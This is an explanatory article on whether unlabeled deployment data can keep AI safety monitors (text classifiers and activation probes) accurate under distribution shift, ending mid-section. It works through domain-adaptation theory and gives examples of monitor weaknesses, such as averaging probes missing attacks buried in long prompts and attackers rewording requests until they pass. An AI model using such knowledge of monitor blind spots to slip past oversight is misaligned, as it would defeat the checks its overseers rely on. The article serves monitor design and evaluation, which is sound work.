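# When unlabeled deployment data can repair an AI safety monitor, and when it cannot

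## What does a safety monitor need to get right after deployment?

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, internal states or actions and flags the ones that look harmful. Developers fit it on examples labeled "harmful" or "benign", choose a cutoff score, and then run it on live traffic. That traffic has no labels and differs from the examples, often in ways nobody planned for. This is a case of what machine learning calls domain adaptation, where the question is how far unlabeled data from the new setting can make up for the missing labels. The answer depends on what one assumes about the change and which property of the monitor one wants to protect, because a monitor can keep one useful property and lose another.

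### Text classifiers and activation probes

Most monitors now in use are one of two types. The first is the text classifier, a language model that takes the conversation as text and returns a verdict. It is usually smaller than the model it guards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers of this type that guard Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. When they detect a potentially dangerous cybersecurity request, they block it, and a less capable model answers instead.

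An activation probe skips the text. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long vector of numbers, a hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier on those vectors. The simplest version takes a weighted sum of each vector's entries, averages over the n tokens, and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ + b )

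Here hⱼ is the hidden state at token j, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ is the logistic function. The guarded model computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe is the only extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that their best probes matched prompted language models at spotting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. However, Bakker and Louizos (2026) explain in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that a probe's weights are only meaningful in one model's coordinates, so a new model may need newly labeled activations and a newly validated probe.

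Production systems tend to follow an activation monitor with a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier. A weighted mix of the two scores determines the final decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that pause an answer midstream while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. Monitors also watch for misconduct by the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior and stop it automatically. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company applies such monitoring whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools in external deployment.

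### Plenty of examples, few labels

Live traffic supplies unlabeled examples. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in shadow deployment on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anyone with access to the logs can compute these rates. If nearly all traffic is benign, the system flags at most about 0.05% of benign exchanges. But the flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

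Someone has to decide which exchanges were harmful, and those decisions are expensive. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts to curate and label their short attack prompts, along with benign lookalikes such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Labeling takes even more work when violations are rare. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a reviewer who drew turns at random would have to read about 1.2 million to find 100 violations. OpenAI used automatic labels for the forecast and warns that they may be imprecise for such rare behaviors. It also looked only at ChatGPT traffic from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, so even the examples available for labeling come from a selected group of users.

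Labels also arrive late. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a safety classifier produces no error signal on its own when its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and that periodic offline checks may not find the drop until days or weeks later.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A monitor flags an example when its score reaches a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful examples it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign examples it flags. The monitor's operating point is the pair of these rates at the threshold in use. Prevalence is the share of all examples that are harmful. It depends on the traffic, not the monitor, but it largely determines how likely a flagged example is to be harmful.

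Suppose that 0.1% of requests are harmful, and that a monitor has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 80 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 benign requests, which is 999. So 80 of its 1,079 flags are correct, about 7 in 100. Writing π for prevalence, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

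share of flags that are correct = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

At the harassment prevalence that OpenAI forecast, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct at the same operating point. This is a good reason to use a lightweight probe first and send what it flags to a second stage that uses more compute. A false positive from the probe then leads to some extra computation instead of denying a user an answer.

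Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably benign. It calls this extra coverage a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on benign security questions. The large weight on ordinary traffic is reasonable given how much of it there is.

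Better training can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained biology classifier cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. To achieve this, the company rewrote the rules that define harmful content, consulted experts and built new training data. Such repairs take a lot of work, and unlabeled data is appealing because it might make that work unnecessary.

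Studies throughout this research report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often as their only measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) stress that AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it cannot show whether the threshold in use still works.

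All of these rates depend on the examples used to measure them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring system has a recall (true-positive rate) of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The expert-validated test set mixes borderline cases from production, conversations that the company's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. OpenAI built the set to be hard, so recall on actual traffic could be higher. It could also be lower if attackers are doing something the set doesn't cover.

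### How deployment data can differ

Each example x has a label y. Developers fit the monitor and set its threshold using labeled source data from a distribution p(x, y). The deployment data come from another distribution, q(x, y), and the operator sees only x. The theory classifies differences between p and q by what stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of harm given the input does not (q(x) differs from p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x)). Long prompts are an example. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones, in which an attack request sat before, after or among whole repositories of code. The surrounding code does not make the request less harmful. The simple averaging probe missed about 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones, presumably because averaging dilutes the signal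 from a few harmful tokens among hundreds of thousands of benign ones. It flagged only 0.5% of long benign prompts, so the number of alarms would not have revealed the problem.

The kind of shift an operator faces depends partly on what the monitor takes as input. That example is covariate shift if x means the full text, but it may not be if x means the averaged vector, which is all the probe receives. An average that indicated a harmless coding question among short prompts can come from a buried attack among long ones.

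Label shift is a change in prevalence alone, so q(y) differs from p(y), but harmful and benign examples each look the same as before, meaning q(x|y) = p(x|y). For example, a forum post might send a crowd of new users to try familiar attacks, raising the prevalence in the earlier example from 0.1% to 1%. The true positive rate stays at 80%, the false positive rate stays at 1%, and AUROC does not change. But about 45 flags in 100 are now correct, up from 7, and a threshold that made sense before may now be too lenient.

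Concept shift means that the probability of harm given the input changes, so q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). Most label shift also fits this definition, as the jump from 7 to 45 shows, but the distinctive cases are those that a change in prevalence cannot explain. In a 2026 post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says that it wants to block the model from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, and puts those that other models can already find in a lower-risk category. A request can therefore move into the lower-risk category when a competitor's model improves, even if the wording of the request stays the same. Anthropic also says that a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack in who is doing the work and under what authorization, which the text of a request may not show.

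Real traffic can shift in more than one way at once. In Leong's test streams, the shifted data were mostly harmful prompts and the reference data were benign, so the new class mix, new wording, or both could have triggered an alarm.

### What "trustworthy" can mean

People who call a monitor trustworthy after deployment may mean that harmful examples still score above benign ones, that the threshold still gives the error rates the developers intended, or that the operator knows the monitor's actual error rates.

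A toy calculation shows how a monitor's error rates can change even when it ranks examples just as well. Suppose raw scores, before the logistic function, are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign examples and 3.17 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives the same operating point as before, with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and an AUROC of about 0.987. If every score rises by 0.5 in deployment, the AUROC stays the same because the order of the examples doesn't change, but the false-positive rate rises to 3.4% and the true-positive rate to 91%. If every score instead drops by 0.5, the monitor flags only 0.24% of benign requests and 63% of harmful ones. Users would probably welcome the drop because fewer benign requests are flagged, but it is the more dangerous change because the monitor misses more harmful requests.

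An operator can infer more about a monitor's AUROC from its two error rates than the reverse. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful examples and 1% of benign ones, there is a 0.80 × 0.99, or about 0.79, probability that it flags a random harmful example but not a random benign one. The harmful example scores higher whenever this happens, so AUROC must be at least that high. This bound depends on both error rates, so an operator who restores only the false-positive rate has no such assurance about the ranking.

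Knowing the monitor's error rates is a separate requirement. In the case that Shire and Kim study, the language model changes but the probe's threshold does not, and the operator still believes that the probe flags 1% of benign prompts. That may still be true, but the operator can't check without labels or some substitute for them. By contrast, an operator who knows that a monitor now misses half of all attacks can plan around it by adding human review or restricting access.

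Unlabeled data may be enough to get one of these things right but not the others. In the toy case, an operator who noticed that the whole distribution of scores had moved up by 0.5 could raise the threshold by 0.5. This would restore both error rates exactly if nothing else had changed, but the scores alone may not show whether anything else had.

### Three uses for unlabeled data

An operator can use unlabeled deployment data to adapt the monitor by refitting its weights, rescaling its features or moving its threshold. The aim is to improve the monitor's ranking or its error rates. Adaptation changes live decisions, so a bad adaptation causes new harm.

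Or the operator can leave the monitor unchanged and use the data to decide when it should abstain and pass an example to a person or a larger model. Kramár and colleagues' cascade works roughly this way. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very high or very low and sends the uncertain middle, about 8% of cases in one configuration, to a larger language model. They chose the cutoffs on labeled validation data. Unlabeled deployment data would be useful if the operator also wanted the monitor to abstain on inputs that look unlike anything in the source data, even when the probe's score is very high or very low.

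The remaining use of unlabeled data is to estimate the monitor's error rates on current traffic. The estimate doesn't change any of the monitor's verdicts, but it helps the operator decide whether to keep the monitor running, pay for labels, or take it out of service. If the estimate is wrong, the operator may leave a failing monitor in place and trust it more than before.

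## Why are unlabeled data not enough without assumptions?

Suppose an operator sees only a monitor's verdict on each exchange, "flag" or "pass". In the source data, 10% of exchanges were harmful. The monitor had a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so out of 1,000 exchanges it flagged 80 harmful ones and 90 benign ones, or 17% in all. In deployment it flags 31%, and the operator wants to know how many of the verdicts are now wrong.

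### One flag rate, three explanations

The change could be label shift, in which case the true-positive and false-positive rates are still 80% and 10%, and only the prevalence of harmful exchanges, π, has changed. The flag rate is 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), which equals 0.31 when π is 0.30, so harmful exchanges would be three times as common as before.

The rise in flags could also be covariate shift, which here means that flagged and passed exchanges are each as likely to be harmful as before. In the source data, 80 of the 170 flagged exchanges were harmful (47%), as were 20 of the 830 that passed (2.4%). If those shares still hold, 1,000 deployment exchanges include about 146 harmful ones among the 310 flagged and about 17 among the 690 that passed, a prevalence of about 16%.

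Alternatively, only the benign traffic may have changed. A company that trains security staff might have signed up, and its harmless questions look a lot like attacks. In this case, prevalence is still 10% and the monitor still catches 80% of attacks, so 80 of the 310 flags are correct. The other 230 fall on the 900 benign exchanges, a false-positive rate of about 26%.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift | Changed benign traffic |
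|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 30% | 16% | 10% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 20% | 26% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 77% | 47% | 26% |
| Error (share of all verdicts that are wrong) | 13% | 18% | 25% |

The right response depends on which column describes what happened. Under label shift, attacks have become more common, and the operator might want a lower threshold and more reviewers. If only the benign traffic changed, the same response would annoy even more innocent users.

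More unlabeled data won't help the operator choose among the three explanations, because all three predict a flag rate of exactly 31%. A larger sample only estimates that rate more precisely, to within about 0.1 percentage points with a million exchanges instead of about 9 with 100.

The same 31% flag rate could also have a worse explanation. Attackers may have learned to disguise their requests, cutting the true-positive rate to 20%, while benign traffic began to trigger the monitor more often, raising the false-positive rate to 32%. In that case, 37% of the verdicts are wrong. Without assumptions, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the flagged exchanges could be exactly the harmful ones or exactly the benign ones.

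Most of the theory is about error in this sense. It's a crude measure for a safety monitor because it counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally. A monitor that never flagged anything would have had an error of 10% on the source data, lower than the 11% of the monitor in the example. But the ambiguity also affects other measures. The table's explanations imply different false-positive rates, and the disguised attacks would greatly change the true-positive rate.

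### When the data determine the error

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the difficulty is general. They assume the operator knows the exact source distribution p(x, y) of inputs and labels and the exact distribution q(x) of deployment inputs, which is more than any real operator knows. The operator does not know q(y|x), the probability that a given deployment input is harmful. A quantity is identifiable if the assumptions and unlimited data leave only one possible value for it. In Proposition 1, they show that, without further assumptions, a classifier's accuracy in deployment is identifiable if and only if q(y|x) is.

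In one direction, an operator who knows q(y|x) can calculate the classifier's error rate by averaging the probability of a wrong verdict over inputs drawn from q(x).

For the other direction, suppose that two candidates, q₁ and q₂, both fit everything the operator knows but differ on some inputs that occur in deployment. Build a classifier that passes an input wherever q₁ gives harm a higher probability than q₂ does, and flags it wherever q₁ gives harm a lower probability. On every such input this classifier is wrong more often under q₁. The gap between its two possible errors is

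Σₓ q(x) · |q₁(harm|x) − q₂(harm|x)|

which is greater than zero. So the same data are compatible with two different errors for this classifier, and its accuracy isn't identifiable.

In the example, 77% of flagged exchanges and 8.7% of passed ones are harmful under label shift. If the benign traffic changed instead, the figures are 26% and 2.9%. Harm is more likely under label shift for both flagged and passed exchanges, so the constructed classifier passes everything. Its error is 30% under label shift and 10% if the benign traffic changed.

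The proposition covers classifiers in general, but a particular one can be easier to assess. For example, an operator who knew that 10% of exchanges were harmful would know that a monitor that never flags has a 10% error rate, even without knowing which exchanges were harmful. This doesn't help much with repairing a monitor, because choosing a better classifier means comparing many of them. Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best possible predictor.

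It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (their Corollary 1). Any method computes its estimate from p(x, y) and q(x), so it must return the same estimate for two situations that share both. In the example, a method that always returned 19% would be off by 6 percentage points whether the true error is 13% or 25%, and any other estimate would be further off in one of the two cases.

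The same problem can arise when the data contain more information than a bare verdict. Garg and colleagues also give an example with a continuous input, in which benign and harmful examples each follow a bell curve and the two curves overlap. The deployment data contain the same two curves in different proportions. Label shift would produce this distribution of inputs, but covariate shift can produce exactly the same one.

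To compare this with the verdict example, suppose the monitor's input is a score with standard deviation 1 in each class and means of 0 for benign exchanges and 2.12 for harmful ones. With a threshold of 1.28, the monitor flags 80% of harmful exchanges and 10% of benign ones, as before. If the mix of the benign and harmful score curves then changes from 90:10 to 70:30, the monitor again flags 31% of exchanges. Under label shift, the error is still 13% and the prevalence is 30%. Under covariate shift, the error is about 16% and the prevalence about 19%, calculated numerically. The covariate-shift error was 18% when the operator saw only verdicts, so seeing the score brings the two explanations closer together, but they still disagree.

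Garg and colleagues state that in their example the two errors differ for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the last line of their derivation has a sign error. With the sign corrected, the two errors are equal at one threshold. If harmful and benign examples were equally common in the source data, for instance, that threshold lies midway between the two curves. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the two errors differ.

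The operator could determine q(y|x) if they knew that either assumption held. Under covariate shift, q(y|x) equals p(y|x), as long as every deployment input also had positive probability in the source data. Under label shift, the operator can work out the new prevalence and use it to calculate q(y|x). But the operator can't tell from the unlabeled data which assumption to use.

### A bound with one term out of reach

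An operator who can't compute the error might settle for an upper limit on it. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on source data should do well on data from elsewhere. The bound that came out of this line of work is the best-known result in the field. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives it in this form, for every classifier h in a class H:

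deployment error of h ≤ source error of h + A + λ

The class H is the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all linear probes on a given hidden state. The source error of h is measured on the labeled examples.

The term A measures the shift in inputs between source and deployment that classifiers in H can detect. Two classifiers in H may disagree with each other at different rates on source inputs and on deployment inputs. A is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair.

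λ is the joint error of the best single classifier in H, which is the smallest sum of source error and deployment error that any classifier in H achieves. If λ is small, some classifier in H does well on both source and deployment data.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong in deployment, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the deployment error of h is at most the deployment error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. Switching from deployment inputs to source inputs changes the rate of disagreement by at most A. On source inputs, h and h* disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

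Unlabeled data can estimate A because checking whether two classifiers disagree doesn't require labels. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that estimating A amounts to training a classifier to tell source inputs from deployment inputs. If the best such classifier does no better than chance, A is close to zero.

The estimate can need a lot of data. With m unlabeled examples from each side, the version that Redko and colleagues present adds a term for sampling error:

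4 √( (2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

Here δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails, and V is the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on d features, V is d + 1, so a linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers has V = 4,097. With δ at 5%, a million examples from each side give this probe a sampling term of about 1.4, which is useless as a limit on an error that can't exceed 1. A billion examples from each side bring the term down to about 0.05. Bounds like this are usually pessimistic, and the real estimate may be much better than the guarantee, but more data does shrink the uncertainty.

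More unlabeled data does not help determine λ, because λ depends on deployment errors, and so on deployment labels. In the worked example, the monitor's verdict is the only input, so there are just four possible classifiers: follow the monitor, reverse it, flag everything or flag nothing. The monitor's source error is 0.11 and A is 0.14 (the jump from 17% to 31%), whichever explanation is true. But λ is 0.24 under label shift, 0.26 under covariate shift and 0.20 if the benign traffic changed, so the operator would have to know which explanation is true in order to know λ.

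Those values put the bound at 49%, 51% and 45%, while the true errors are 13%, 18% and 25%. The bound is correct but loose, and here it is lowest where the monitor does worst. When prevalence stays at 10%, flagging nothing has an error of only 10% on both sides, which makes λ small and lowers the bound. A small λ means that some classifier has low error on both sides, not that the deployed monitor is that classifier or that anyone would want to deploy such a classifier.

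Redko and colleagues find some version of these three terms in almost all of the bounds they survey, and they note that estimating the last one usually requires some labeled deployment data. Choosing a more flexible class of classifiers can lower λ, because one of them may fit both settings, but it also raises A, because the class is better at telling the two sets of inputs apart.

### Which assumptions are enough?

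*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, an algorithm needs both a small A and a small λ, even if it uses the unlabeled deployment data to choose a classifier. The bound alone doesn't show this, because it applies to any classifier in H, including one chosen without the deployment data.

They consider three assumptions: covariate shift holds, A is small, and λ is small. If A and λ are both small, the bound guarantees low deployment error for a classifier with low source error. Covariate shift with only one of them small is not enough. In either case, for any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, however large, there is a way of labeling the deployment inputs that satisfies the assumptions and, with probability at least 1/2, gives the algorithm an error of at least 1/2, which is no better than random guessing.

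The paper uses a simple example to show what happens when λ is large. Each input has a feature between 0 and 1, and each classifier flags everything below some cutoff. Twelve equally spaced points along this range are numbered 0 to 11. The even-numbered points are deployment inputs, all harmful, and the odd-numbered points are source inputs, all benign.

Covariate shift holds, since no point has one label in the source data and another in deployment. These classifiers also can barely distinguish the source inputs from the deployment inputs. Any interval on the line contains nearly equal numbers of source and deployment points, so the shares in it differ by at most 1/6, or 1/1000 if there are a thousand points on each side. But a cutoff that passes every source point catches at most one deployment point. No cutoff has low error on both the source and deployment data, so λ is close to 1.

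If the deployment points were benign as well, a monitor that passes everything would be perfect. But the labeled source data and the unlabeled deployment data would be exactly the same as before, so an algorithm that gets this version right must get the other almost entirely wrong.

A different example shows why A has to be small. The classifiers are the same, but all of the source data are at 0.9 and labeled benign, and all of the deployment data are at 0.5. If the deployment inputs are harmful, a cutoff of 0.7 classifies both datasets perfectly. If they are benign, a cutoff of 0.1 does. In both cases λ is zero and covariate shift holds, so an operator who knew both facts for certain would still have no idea whether to flag the new traffic. The source data never covered this new kind of input, which makes this the simpler of the two failures and probably the more familiar.

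Ben-David and colleagues point out that their constructions still work if covariate shift is required to come with overlap, meaning that everything in deployment also had some probability in the source data. Giving each missing point a tiny probability in the source data technically satisfies this requirement, but a sample of any realistic size will almost never include those points.

This also explains an apparent conflict with Garg and colleagues, who conclude that the error is identifiable under covariate shift with overlap. They assume perfect knowledge of both distributions, so they can look up p(y|x) for every input, however rare, but a real operator has only samples. When there are far more possible inputs than samples, hardly any input appears in both samples, and any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. Safety monitors are in this position if the input is the full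 text, because two users almost never write the same long conversation. The covariate shift assumption can therefore be true and still be of little use without a further assumption about how similar inputs relate to each other.

### How much data would it take?

In 2012, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, put a number on this. They allow very generous assumptions. Covariate shift holds. Every input is at least half as likely in the source data as in deployment, so overlap is strong. The class H contains only two classifiers, "flag everything" and "pass everything", and the operator knows that one of them is perfect in deployment. Since these two disagree on every input in both settings, A is zero. In the notation of Redko and colleagues, an algorithm that must reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ will still fail on some problem of this type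 whenever

labeled source examples + unlabeled deployment examples < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N )

where N is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below 1/2.

To see where the square root comes from, imagine that half of all possible inputs are harmful and half are benign, with no pattern to which is which. The source data are drawn evenly from all of them. Deployment inputs come from only one half, so they are either all harmful or all benign, and the operator only needs to learn which. The operator learns nothing from an unlabeled deployment input unless it matches a labeled source input. As with shared birthdays in a group, matches become likely only once the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of possible inputs.

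This requirement is hopeless for language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 twenty-token prompts, so with ε and δ both at 10%, the bound is about 10^47 examples. Yet a single labeled deployment example would solve the problem, because all the deployment examples share its label. This contrast, which Redko and colleagues point out, is the most practically useful part of the theorem, although real deployments are never so uniform that one label is enough.

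In practice, similar prompts tend to be similarly harmful, and a monitor relies on this. Formally, L limits how sharply the label can change as the input changes. Ben-David and Urner prove a similar bound under this limit: for d features, each between 0 and 1, the total number of examples must be at least √( (L + 1)^d · (1 − 2(ε + δ)) ). With L = 3, d = 50 and the same ε and δ, that is more than 800 trillion examples. The limit helps much more when there are few features.

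Even with no shift, unlabeled data help less than one might expect. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) compared ordinary learning with learning that also uses unlabeled examples from the same distribution. They concluded, roughly, that the unlabeled examples don't improve the guarantees on how many labels are needed without very strong assumptions about how the labels relate to the inputs.

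Unlabeled deployment data provably help in some settings. Redko and colleagues describe a case that translates easily to a linear probe. Suppose two kinds of attack lie at opposite ends of a line, with benign requests in the middle. No linear probe can flag both ends and pass the middle. If deployment traffic contains only one kind of attack, the unlabeled data show which end has traffic, and the operator can choose the probe that covers it. No amount of labeled source data alone would show which probe to choose. Requests at each end must still have the same labels as before, so the operator is relying on covariate shift.

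Ben-David and Urner also have a positive result of this kind. Their algorithm divides the input space into small boxes, discards every source example whose box contains no deployment example, and fits the best classifier to the rest. This works if the labels don't change within a box and the source data are not too sparse where the deployment data are dense. Most of the examples can then be unlabeled, and the algorithm needs only as many labels as ordinary learning does. The number of unlabeled examples it needs grows with the number of boxes, which is exponential in the number of features.

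### Are real shifts this bad?

Many practitioners would reply that these are worst cases and that real shifts are milder, and they have a good point. Nobody expects harmful and benign prompts to alternate along a line at ever finer intervals, for example. Ben-David and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. They prove that a bad labeling exists for every algorithm, but not how often similar labelings occur.

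Experiments also support this. Garg and colleagues estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence on unlabeled data. Across a range of image and text benchmarks, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but the errors were still large when the new data contained subpopulations absent from the training data.

That exception matters for safety monitors, which regularly receive new kinds of requests, some from people trying to get past them. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until it passes is searching for harmful inputs that the monitor classifies as benign, and the worst cases consist of such inputs. The creators of image benchmarks weren't searching for them. A severe shift can also happen without an attacker, as when longer prompts were enough to defeat Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe.

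Recent theory tries to estimate the difficulty an operator should expect on average, which can be low even when the worst case is hopeless. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* treats the true situation as a random draw from a set of possible ones, each with its own source distribution, deployment distribution and correct classifier. It measures difficulty by how uncertain the deployment labels remain given the labeled source sample and the unlabeled deployment sample. The paper proves that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on the risk of any learner.

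In the verdict example, suppose the operator considers the three explanations in the table equally likely. Seeing a flag rate of 31% doesn't change those odds, since all three predict it. Averaged over the explanations, a flagged exchange then has a 50% chance of being harmful, which is as uncertain as a label can be. If past experience suggested that label shift was nine times as likely as the other two explanations together, the chance would be about 73%. That estimate is less uncertain only because the operator used knowledge that the unlabeled data didn't contain.

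So the reply is a good answer to the claim that the theorems rule out adaptation, but it doesn't guarantee that adaptation will work in a specific deployment, because "real shifts are mild" is itself an assumption about q(y|x). The evidence for that assumption has to come from earlier shifts where somebody collected labels, and it applies only to the extent that those shifts resemble the current one.

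### What follows for a particular monitor?

The theorems imply that the reason for believing adaptation will improve a monitor must come partly from outside the unlabeled data. Knowing the cause of a change is one such reason. For example, a forum post that spreads familiar attacks points to label shift, and a large new security-training customer points to changed benign traffic. The theorems don't imply that a given monitor has failed or that adapting it will make it worse. An operator who adapts it and happens to be right about the shift will improve it.

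Ben-David and colleagues suggest that a useful assumption should have a precise mathematical form, be strong enough to yield a guarantee, and be something a domain expert can judge for the task at hand. Their impression in 2010 was that very few assumptions in use met all three. Two years later, Ben-David still listed which assumptions make sense in practice as an open question.

Unlabeled data are better at ruling assumptions out than at confirming them. Under label shift, the flag rate in the example must lie between 10% (no harmful traffic) and 80% (only harmful traffic), so a rate of 5% would prove that something other than prevalence had changed. The test is stricter if the operator sees the full score, because the distribution of deployment scores must then be a mixture of the two source curves. Unlabeled data can never contradict covariate shift with overlap, because that assumption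 is compatible with every possible distribution of deployment inputs.

Weak outside knowledge can also narrow the range of possible error rates. The error rate is at least as large as the gap between the flag rate and the prevalence. If the operator is confident that no more than 10% of the traffic is harmful, a flag rate of 31% means that at least 21% of all verdicts are false alarms. This bound requires no assumption about what kind of shift occurred.

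If prevalence is exactly 10%, the error lies between 21%, if the monitor catches every attack, and 41%, if it catches none. The operator would know that the monitor raises too many false alarms, but not whether it still detects harm. Labeling 100 randomly chosen flags would usually distinguish the table's three explanations, because the share of correct flags is 77%, 47% or 26%. Finding out how many attacks get through takes more labels, because only 2% to 9% of the exchanges that pass are harmful in those three cases.

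## When can a change in the rate of harm be corrected?

Unlabeled data help most under label shift, when only the prevalence of harm has changed. An operator with good reason to believe this has happened can estimate the new prevalence from the flag rate, then use it to update the monitor's probabilities and threshold. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much harder to know the monitor's error rates accurately enough, especially when harm is rare, and to know that they still hold.

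### From flag rate to prevalence

Label shift leaves the monitor's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) unchanged, so at a new prevalence π,

flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

and rearranging gives

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the monitor in the last section, with a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 10% and a flag rate of 31%, the estimated rate of harm is (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 30%.

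Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' outputs. These judges do nearly the same job as a safety monitor, so much of the recent evidence comes from studies of them.

The formula is unstable when the monitor's TPR is close to its FPR. If the TPR is 12% and the FPR is 10%, the denominator is 0.02, so an error of 1 percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of 50 points in the estimated prevalence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability for language-model judges.

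### More than two classes

Some monitors sort exchanges into several classes, such as "cyberattack", "biological weapon" and "benign". Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the correction to this case and call it black-box shift estimation. For each verdict i,

q(verdict i) = Σⱼ p(verdict i | class j) · q(class j)

The operator measures the left side on unlabeled deployment data. The probabilities p(verdict i | class j) come from labeled source data and form a table called the confusion matrix. The class shares q(class j) are then the only unknowns in a set of linear equations. Since the method uses only verdicts, the monitor can be a black box, and can be biased or inaccurate.

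Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is label shift, which for a monitor means that the mix of attacks among harmful requests and the mix of tasks among benign requests have not changed. The equations only need the monitor's error rates on harmful and benign requests to stay the same, which follows from label shift. If benign prompts get longer but the monitor flags long and short ones equally often, the equations still hold.

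The second assumption is that the source data contain every class that occurs in deployment. If a new type of attack appears after the developers collected their data, the confusion matrix has no column for it.

The third is that the confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that the equations have only one solution. For a binary monitor, this means that TPR and FPR differ. The condition is stricter with three classes. It fails, for example, if a monitor responds to cyberattacks and biological threats in exactly the same way, because we can then estimate only their combined rate from the verdicts. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, or using the monitor's probabilities instead of its verdicts.

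*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the general condition. The class shares are identifiable if the distributions of the monitor's output for the different classes are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. Otherwise, different class shares can produce the same distribution of outputs. For example, if the scores for borderline requests are distributed like an even mixture of benign and harmful scores, a surge of borderline requests looks the same as equal surges of benign and harmful ones. With only two classes, the condition is that harmful and benign exchanges have different score distributions. Even a poor monitor satisfies this, though estimating the shares with it may take an enormous amount of data.

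An operator can check the third assumption on source data before deployment, but whether the first holds depends on what changes afterwards. Lipton and colleagues think the first assumption fits cases where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. It is plausible for a monitor if "harmful" means that the user intends an attack, because the intention comes first and shapes the request. It is less plausible if "harmful" means that the text violates a written policy, because the text then determines the label.

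### Using the whole score

A verdict discards most of the information in a score. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses the scores directly. It treats each score as the probability of harm at the source prevalence. Starting from that prevalence, it repeats two steps:

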